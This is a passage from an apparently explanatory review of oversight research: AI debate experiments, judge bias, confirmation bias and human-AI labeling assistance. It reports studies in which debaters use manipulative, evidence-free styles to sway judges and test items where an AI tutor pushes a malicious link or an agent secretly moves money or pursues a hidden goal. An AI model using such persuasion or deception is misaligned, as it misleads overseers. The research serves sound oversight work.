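The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests can check, and 120 visual puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate (macro-F1 points) | Change in right solutions accepted | Change in wrong solutions accepted |
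|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | +3.4 | −0.6 |

The gain compares a full debate with the proposer's one-sided defense. The last two columns, in percentage points, compare a judge who sees only the solution with one who also sees the critic's opening statement.

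In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with debate than with the one-sided defense, and rejected right ones about as often. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception to the idea that critics mainly make judges more skeptical. It had been accepting too few solutions, and the critic's opening led it to accept many more right ones and a few more wrong ones.

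Elasky and colleagues think a pair benefits only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs without a gain. Their critics were no better than the judges, to within about a point, and their judges mostly stopped checking once a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% with one.

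Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more. There are only five pairs, and the three that benefited are also the most capable. Another experiment supports the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Without a critic, the stronger judge scored 0.81 and the original 0.69, while scores with debate stayed at about 0.83. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points.

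In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. A designer who knew the critic was better than the judge could have used the critic's verdict directly and lost very little accuracy. The judge would still be useful as a safeguard against a dishonest critic, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether they saw only the critic's opening statement or the full debate. Arnesen and colleagues had found similar results when the judge could not see the story. If this holds for people, a labeler could get most of the benefit of a debate from the classifier's label and one independent critique.

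### People who start with a belief

Labelers bring their own beliefs, and few debate experiments have measured the effect of those beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared judges who held mainstream beliefs with skeptics, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which many people already have strong views. Carro and colleagues, who built on this design, report that debate beat consultancy in the 2025 study as well as in their own, and that the human judges in the 2025 study gained less from debate than theirs did.

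Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, because they wanted people to have beliefs but not firm ones. The experiment worked like this:

1. A participant chooses between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They choose between two specific statements on the subject and say how confident they are. One says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other says that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.
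3. They read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or question a single consultant who argues for one of the statements.
4. They choose again and give a new confidence rating.

In the debate about aircraft, the honest side pointed out that the Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

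By design, about half of the participants started with the wrong general belief. The natural split was fairly even, and where it wasn't, Carro and colleagues removed responses at random from the larger group. Accuracy before the debate therefore isn't an estimate of what the public knows. The balance let them measure harm as well as benefit, since a debate can mislead only people who start out right.

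| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% to 73% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% to 68% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% to 57% |

Only the 16-point gain in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet people became much more confident. A labeler who feels more confident after talking to one adviser may be no more accurate.

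The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooled across all 324 people, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. The group with the largest gain had started unusually low.

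Debate's advantage over consultancy is also less certain than it looks from the before-and-after figures. People ended at 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy. With 80 or 90 people in each group, a gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly in the direction people switched.

In the third row, the final question was about a different point in the same subject. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, people might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because people did about as well on the related question as others did on the one debated. But their accuracy on the related question, 58.4%, isn't significantly better than guessing, and the comparison between the two groups is too imprecise to rule out a difference of 13 or 15 points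 in either direction. A debate about one trade log would be far more useful for labeling if it also improved the labels on the next ten.

People who started with the wrong general belief gained most, going from 20.0% to 44.4% right, though most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Those who started with the correct belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. If both changes held in a team where 80% of labelers began with the correct general belief, the team's accuracy would rise from 53% to 65%.

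The participants couldn't look anything up, so they had to take the date of the Concorde's first commercial flight on trust. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements and had no experts check them. We can therefore learn about prior beliefs from the experiment, but little about judges who can inspect the evidence.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also report results for groups, which they formed after collecting individual judgments. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

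The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% measures the effect of the debate on a group's verdict. The benefit of voting is instead the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals who have all read a debate. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points. Weighting by confidence added two more correct groups out of 72, too few to mean much.

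The accuracy of a vote also depends on what the voters believed beforehand. In half of the groups, a majority began with the wrong general belief, and these groups' confidence-weighted verdicts after the debate were right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other half. If a labeling team shares a mistaken idea of what counts as advice, a vote among its members will usually repeat the mistake.

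In the experiment where 127 participants talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. A company would do better to collect separate verdicts than to pay people to discuss the case.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to accept. In the judgments Carro and colleagues pooled for this test, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% when people were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the judgments and barely improved accuracy.

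### The same debates with model judges

When models judged these debates, the results depended heavily on the model. Most of the models already knew the subjects well, so they had less to gain from the debates.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

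Of the four changes, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Gemma may be too weak to evaluate the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debaters to learn from them. This would fit the pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where the weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate. It fits the human results less well, since people were presumably furthest behind the debaters and still benefited. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap directly, and they call the explanation tentative.

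Models were also instructed to hold a correct or incorrect general belief. Among those given an incorrect belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how the models handle conflicting instructions, because each was told both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

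In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, jurors in the minority were about three times as likely as those in the majority to change their answer, and minority jurors gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In juries of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those jurors were also assigned different personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

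### Persuasion that adds no evidence

Human judges may respond to features of an argument that are unrelated to its truth, and judge hacking would exploit this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had blamed. The judges did not see the story, and both models could use only facts from it.

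In 64 of the 68 dialogues, the researchers gave one side a manipulative style that added no new facts, such as a longer or more technical-sounding argument. They did this equally often for the true and false sides. Verdicts moved toward the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is half the difference between how often people believed the first speaker when that speaker was manipulative (69.3%) and when the other speaker was (52.0%), as estimated with the researchers' statistical model. All four kinds of manipulation appeared to work about equally well, but none had a significant effect by itself.

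The researchers had tested each manipulated dialogue on six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments selected for being effective, and a random sample of long or technical arguments might have less effect. The figure is still relevant to a model trained to win debates, because training would also select for effective arguments. The result also shows that arguments chosen because they sway models can sway people.

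Speaking order appeared to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the four dialogues without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. If this effect is real, a labeling tool that always shows the argument for "advice" first would bias every label.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. There were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the stories where the true side spoke first and 51% and 29% on the other two, which may have been harder. The model judges' results don't support that explanation, since the models did at least as well on those two stories before any manipulation. Only running each story in both orders would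 settle the question, and a labeling team could easily vary the order too by randomizing which argument comes first.

The overall accuracy is more worrying than either effect. People who read a debate between two capable models were right about 52% of the time with the two orders combined, and about as often when the debates had no manipulation, which is no better than guessing. The researchers made the task hard by choosing the most suspicious innocent person as the alternative. They also had no group that judged without a debate, so it is unknown whether the debates helped, hurt or had no effect.

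Asking judges to watch for manipulation may not help much. About 55% of people who read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one. The 30% who correctly named the manipulative side were less likely to believe it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Even the most confident people were right less than half the time.

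People who relied on physical evidence sometimes did better. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical clues, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But across all the stories, people who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time.

### Checking a model that is usually right

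In most debate experiments, people are told that one of the two sides must be wrong. A labeler with a good assistant instead knows that the assistant is usually right, and so is tempted to accept its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check answers in that position.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalyzed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could chat with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. People did best when they sent the model no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest.

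This strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answers on the rest, 75% of which are right. The combined score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, without the person evaluating any of the model's answers. The person adds nothing once the model knows everything they know. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, where few people could have known the answer in advance, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy.

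In a pilot experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a short debate, made up of one argument for each of the two possible answers. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so copying its answers would have worked at least as well as the debate.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers for their main experiment. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Everyone saw a long answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research, but this guidance brought no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

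So people who can look at the evidence may still not use it well. A labeler who sees the proposed label "not advice" may search the trade log for harmless steps, find plenty, and stop before step 140. As a precaution, labelers could record their own label before they see the model's. Carro and colleagues' participants gave an answer first, but neither experiment tested whether answering first reduces confirmation bias.

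### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree about whether debate helps, partly because they compare it with different things.

| Study | Judges | What the judge had besides the debate | Debate compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (questions with nothing hidden) | Models | The whole question | The judge answering alone | Mixed |
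| Elasky and colleagues | Models | The problem and a proposed solution | A one-sided defense | Gain in three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Their own knowledge | The same people's earlier answers | Gain of about 10 points when pooled |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | People | Nothing | No comparison without a debate | About 52% right |
| Recchia and colleagues, pilot | People | A chat with the model | The model alone | 73%, against 75% for the model |

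The sharpest conflict is between the gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment and the near-chance accuracy in the detective debates. One likely reason is that Carro and colleagues' debaters could supply facts the judge didn't have. Someone who learns that the Concorde carried passengers has good reason to change their mind. In the detective debates, both sides drew on the same few clues, and the judge had to decide which interpretation was better. Carro and colleagues also suspect that debate helps most when it brings new information. If they are right, debate should help a labeler who has missed step 140 more than one who has read it and can't decide whether it counts as a recommendation.

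The two experiments also differ on confidence, which predicted accuracy in one but not in the other. The same difference may explain this, because people can tell whether they have just learned a relevant fact but may not be able to tell a sound interpretation from a well-presented one. Confidence also predicted accuracy for Khan and colleagues' judges, who had verified quotations to rely on.

Model judges gained from criticism of code and puzzles more consistently than from debates about facts. Part of the reason may be that Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend a falsehood. Another reason is probably that a judge can test a criticism of code by tracing an example through the program, but can only decide whether to believe a claim that a supercomputer reached a certain speed in 2022. In a trade log,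 a labeler could check a debater's claim about what the agent wrote at step 140, but would need another source to check a claim about how the broker handled the order.

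## Assistance on cases where the model is unsure

A low-confidence alarm sends the labeler the inputs that were hardest for the model, and an assistant built on a similar model will probably do poorly on them too. *Deferred cases* are inputs that a model passes to people because its confidence is low. Three linked studies measured how assistance affects people's accuracy, two of them on deferred cases and the third on a wider set of safety-related judgments.

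Rishub Jain was a lead author of all three studies. He was at Google DeepMind for the first, and members of that team have since left to start the nonprofit Sampura Research. The later two studies reuse many of the first one's methods, so the three confirm each other less than unrelated studies would.

### Dividing fact-checks between a model and people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example might be the claim that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct label.

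The model in the study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks that people had written out in full. It checks a sentence like this:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which have to match the search results word for word.
4. It explains what the evidence shows about each claim and gives the claim a verdict.
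5. It gives the whole sentence a verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining runs returned "accurate," that is the verdict, with a confidence of 61%.

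Over all the sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and a single person working without its help 75.1%. But 280 sentences had a confidence of 62% or less. On those the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore took people's labels for the 280 sentences and the model's for the other 1,638, where it was right about 92% of the time. The combined accuracy was

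0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%.

This is 1.6 points better than the model alone, or about 30 more correct labels. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

### Evidence without a verdict

The model did worse than people on the 280 sentences, but its output could still help them, because a model can find a good web page and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help from the model, and each of the others saw a different part of its output. All ten could do their own research online.

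For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the full output has five parts. It lists the model's searches and their results. It quotes pages that say how much vitamin C strawberries contain and how much an adult needs. It then reasons from these quotations, gives a verdict, and states a confidence. These were the results for some of the groups:

| What people saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
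|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two such outputs, arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

These are accuracies for individual people. The 71.3% in the first row is unrelated to the earlier majority-vote figure of 71.3%, which covers all 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and was not published.

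A chart in the study gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives it as 67.3%. The weighted average of the split figures supports the appendix (0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%), so quotations raised accuracy by about six points rather than four.

Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict together made people far more accurate where the model was right and far less accurate where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. People without help correctly judged 61.5% of the sentences the model got wrong, so the drop there shows clear over-reliance. It occurred despite several on-screen warnings that the output could be misleading, and adding the model's confidence to the full output didn't prevent it. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also did significantly worse on the model's mistakes. A bare verdict lowered accuracy there too, but that drop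 could be due to chance.

Quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy where the model was right without lowering it where the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the evidence may be good even when the verdict is wrong. Someone who reads only the quotations can use them without repeating the model's mistake. For the trade log, this would mean showing the labeler step 140 and the customer's earlier messages without the assistant's opinion on whether they amount to advice.

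The benefit of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. The gain over no help has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons. If none of the nine forms of help worked and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. Quotations were significantly better than only two of the other eight forms, debate and the verdict with a confidence figure.

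Jain and colleagues also ran some of the conditions with a bonus that doubled people's pay if they got at least 80% of their labels right. With the bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When they could earn the bonus, unaided people did better on the sentences the model got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4%), so some of them had probably not been trying very hard without it. The bonus did not stop people from over-relying on the reasoning and verdicts.

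Every form of help slowed people down, and bare search results slowed them the most. By contrast, the court reviewers in Worledge and colleagues' experiment saved time with an assistant. They had to find facts in a fixed set of filings, whereas a fact-checker who sees a quotation from a web page may open the page and keep reading.

The two opposing outputs in the last row amount to a debate with one turn each and no replies. They neither caused over-reliance nor helped, and people may have ignored them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue for a verdict it would not have chosen, so the result is weak evidence against debate in general. It agrees, though, with Parrish and colleagues' finding that opposing arguments add little for people who can look at the evidence themselves.

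### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they repeated the condition with quotations and let people from all the earlier groups return. On the 280 sentences, the 264 participants were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Combining those votes with the model's labels for the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

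The corresponding figure with unaided people was 89.3%, but it came from the first wave of the study, when the raters were new to the task. Some of the two-point difference may therefore come from practice.

A later wave allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers ran the unaided and assisted conditions at the same time and with the same pool of practiced raters. Unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 sentences, and from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set. Combining the model's labels with unaided votes gave 90.3%, and combining them with quotation-assisted votes gave 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Showing raters the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004).

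The 91.3% is good evidence for dividing the work between people and a model, though it only weakly supports assisting people. The later wave collected fewer ratings per sentence, which may be why neither of its totals reached 91.3%.

It isn't clear what the raters had learned. They may have become better at searching, or seen some of the same sentences again. Since people could take part in more than one experiment, some of the unaided raters had probably used the assistant before and may have picked up good habits from it, in which case the assistant was still useful as training.

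Labelers who have never seen a trade log may be more like the second-wave raters, and could benefit from quotations at first. After a few weeks, the quotations might no longer help, and showing verdicts might do harm. A company could detect this by always having a few labelers work without help on a sample of the queue.

### Showing two candidate answers

Quotations work well as help for fact-checking because the web usually has a relevant page to quote. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried other forms of help on a much wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, questions about the long stories in QuALITY, and transcripts that people had to check for suspicious behavior by an AI assistant.

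The model, GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and gave its confidence each time. Xu and colleagues selected the tenth of each question set where the model was least confident, except in one set, where they selected a fifth. They used some of these questions to set thresholds and the remaining 122 for the test. The model got 46 of the 122 right (37.7%), while a person working alone was right 28.4% of the time. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people did better than the model on the deferred cases.

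In the first form of help, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. In the second, the model split the question into subtasks and passed some to a person.

| Help | All 122 questions | 46 the model got right | 76 the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

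Showing people two candidate answers from the model raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. People adopted one of the model's suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the second candidate was sometimes correct, while those who rejected both were right 28.9% of the time.

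On the questions the model got wrong, people with help did at least as well as people without it, but not much better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the candidates led anyone into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

The gain is also much smaller when people vote. Without help, individuals were right on 28.4% of the questions and a majority vote on 35.2%. With two candidates, individuals were right on 38.3% and the majority on 38.5%. The candidates probably made people's errors more alike, so voting corrected fewer of them. On 20 fact-finding questions, individual accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7% with the candidates, while the majority's fell from 45% to 30%. Twenty questions are too few to prove much, but a company that takes three labels for every flagged input should measure the accuracy of the vote as well as that of each labeler.

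Xu and colleagues read through the questions and found that candidate answers helped most with long texts. On the story questions, individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%, apparently because a candidate answer gave people something specific to look for. Similarly, a labeler working through the 300-step trade log knows what to search for after reading "the agent advised a sale".

The candidates hurt people's performance on tedious puzzles, such as long nested true-or-false expressions, where people seem to have accepted a suggestion instead of working through the steps. People also tended to favor the first candidate over the second, even when the second was right.

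### Splitting a question into subtasks

Subtasks should in theory direct people's effort to the places where the model needs it. Xu and colleagues' version worked like this:

1. The model splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each one and states its confidence.
3. A person answers the subtasks on which the model's confidence is below 80%, and may change the others.
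4. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

This worked reasonably well for chains of facts, such as finding a politician who took one post in the year someone else took another. People could look up each link separately, and the majority's accuracy on fact-finding questions rose from 45% to 55%, while the model alone scored 30%. On the story questions, the majority's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people seem to have added little, since the model passed them almost none of those subtasks and also scored 62.5% alone.

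On the 12 graduate-level science questions, the majority's accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. The unaided figure may be too high because the correct option was always listed first. On some of these questions, the model answered every subtask with high confidence and passed none to a person, but its intermediate reasoning was wrong, and the step that combined the answers could not catch the mistake.

The worst results came from the 17 transcripts with a possibly deceptive assistant. A majority of people judged 9 of them correctly unaided, 13 with two candidate answers, and none with subtasks.

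The model split the topic of the conversation into subtasks but left out the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten subtasks about things like weeds and groundcover plants. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them itself with high confidence.

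The same thing could easily happen with a trade log. A model might split it into subtasks about the fund's price, the size of the order and the broker's confirmation, but include none about whether the agent recommended something to the customer. Correct answers to all of these subtasks would not help the labeler choose a label. Each subtask should therefore refer to the labeling guide, for example by having the labeler decide whether a given step recommends a course of action to a particular person.

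### Corrections lost to help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, revised both forms of help and tested them on a much larger scale, with 3,957 items and 416 people. The items came from eight sets, most of them similar to a safety labeler's work. People judged, for example, whether a message from an AI was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether an agent had secretly pursued a second goal. The items weren't limited to those on which a model had low confidence.

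In the first form of help, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence, so that people would have less reason to defer to its top answer. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into subtasks. It first had to state the overall objective and then explain why each subtask mattered, so that the original question wouldn't get lost. It filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could edit them. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer became the final one.

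| | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Assistance barely changed overall accuracy, but people who had it corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes. Sonnet got roughly 1,370 items wrong. Unaided people were right on about 500 of those, and people given candidate answers were right on about 280. The group given candidate answers made up most of that loss on the items Sonnet got right, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points. With subtasks, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right.

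This is a poor trade-off for a company that wants labels to repair a model. People improved on items the model already gets right, and got worse on items where their labels would have given it new information.

Hiding the ranking and the confidence didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set about deceptive messages and 16% in a set about which of two replies a user preferred. Presumably the explanations still made the wrong candidate more convincing.

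The subtasks often left people with little to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers. On one preference item, all three unaided people chose the reply the user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks pointed toward the other reply, mostly with 100% confidence, and all three people who saw them chose it. However, keeping the objective in view seems to have prevented the complete failure on deception. On the test portion of the deceptive messages, people scored 48.0% with subtasks and 46.9% without help.

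One item shows how this could affect a deferred case. A trading agent buys shares after repeated tips from an insider, and the correct label is "not deceptive" because its report to the manager mentions the tips. All three unaided people gave that label. Three others saw both possible answers, each with an argument, and all three labeled the report deceptive, two with middling confidence and one with less. Sonnet was also wrong, but its confidence was low enough that an automatic rule would have sent the item to a person. That person would have corrected the label if unaided, but would have confirmed the mistake after seeing the arguments.

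The logs of AI agents in the test are the closest match to the trade logs, and help looked better on them. Individual people were right 56.0% of the time without help, 64.8% with candidates and 68.6% with subtasks. But on the same 106 logs, Sonnet alone scored 68.9% and Gemini 71.7%, so copying either model would have worked at least as well. Some of the labels are also doubtful. They seem to record whether the agent achieved its secret goal, so an agent that tried and failed could count as innocent. When Shi and colleagues read one log on which people had supposedly over-relied on the model's warning, they found the data leak the model had described.

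### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so some of the difference between conditions could come from different people taking part. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because people with help did better on the items the model got right and worse on the ones it got wrong. A less able group would probably have done worse on both.

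A mismatch between the assistants and the models used for scoring matters more. Shi and colleagues sorted the items by whether the model's standalone answer was right, but the assistant's advice to people may have differed from that answer. On two of the sets, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. On one of these sets, made up of fact-finding questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers. Much of that loss may come from bad advice on items that the model with web search got right.

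Shi and colleagues also describe two errors that they caught and corrected, either of which could have reversed a conclusion:

- Old ratings had ended up in the unaided condition, so on one set it had about seven votes per question and the assisted conditions about three. Votes with more people are more accurate, which made help look worse than it was.
- The program that read people's answers accepted only one format. On the questions about cultures it threw out 25.8% of the unaided answers and 0.08% of those given with subtasks, because the subtask form kept people to the expected format. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that set.

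A company that tests assistance on its own labelers could make either mistake without noticing, because both come from ordinary differences between two labeling forms.

### Whether low confidence finds the right cases

Sending deferred cases to people improves the final labels only if people do better than the model on them. They did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checks, where the model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy, but mostly did not in the other two studies.

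In Xu and colleagues' full test of 952 questions, the model was right on 68.9% and people's majority vote on 49.9%. People got 85 questions right that the model got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8%. The best confidence-based rule reached 69.3% and sent only 9 of those 85 questions to people.

The model's average confidence shows why:

| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
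|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the model | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

As the threshold for sending a question to people rises from zero, it tends to catch first the questions that nobody gets right. A threshold high enough to catch most of the 85 also catches many that only the model gets right. Even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have reached just 69.5%. A queue built this way would mostly contain inputs that labelers can't judge either, at least without expert knowledge.

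On the transcripts about deception, none of the 39 confidence measures that Xu and colleagues tried could separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no signal. People could still help a lot here, since the deception sets made up 19% of the test but a third of the questions that only people got right.

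People and models were much more evenly matched in Shi and colleagues' study. Unaided people scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%, while a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of item set, confidence measure, adjustment, model, and whether people had help. Even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

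Some of the most useful corrections were on items where the model showed no doubt. Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict in all five runs on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly. A low-confidence alarm would not have sent any of these to a labeler. Where the model's five answers disagreed, whether people or Sonnet did better depended on the subject. On the questions about cultures, people were right and Sonnet wrong 33 times, and the reverse happened 17 times. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right and people wrong 17 times, and the reverse happened 11 times.

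Shi and colleagues also tried using each question's content to choose who should answer it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini rules, based on Xu and colleagues' results, about which kinds of question people answer better, and had it either send each question to a person or answer it itself. Accuracy was about one point lower on average than if the model had answered everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules came from one collection of questions and don't seem to have worked on another, so a company would probably need to compare labelers with its model on actual trade logs before writing rules for them.

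## Labeling shifted inputs, deferred cases and rare positives

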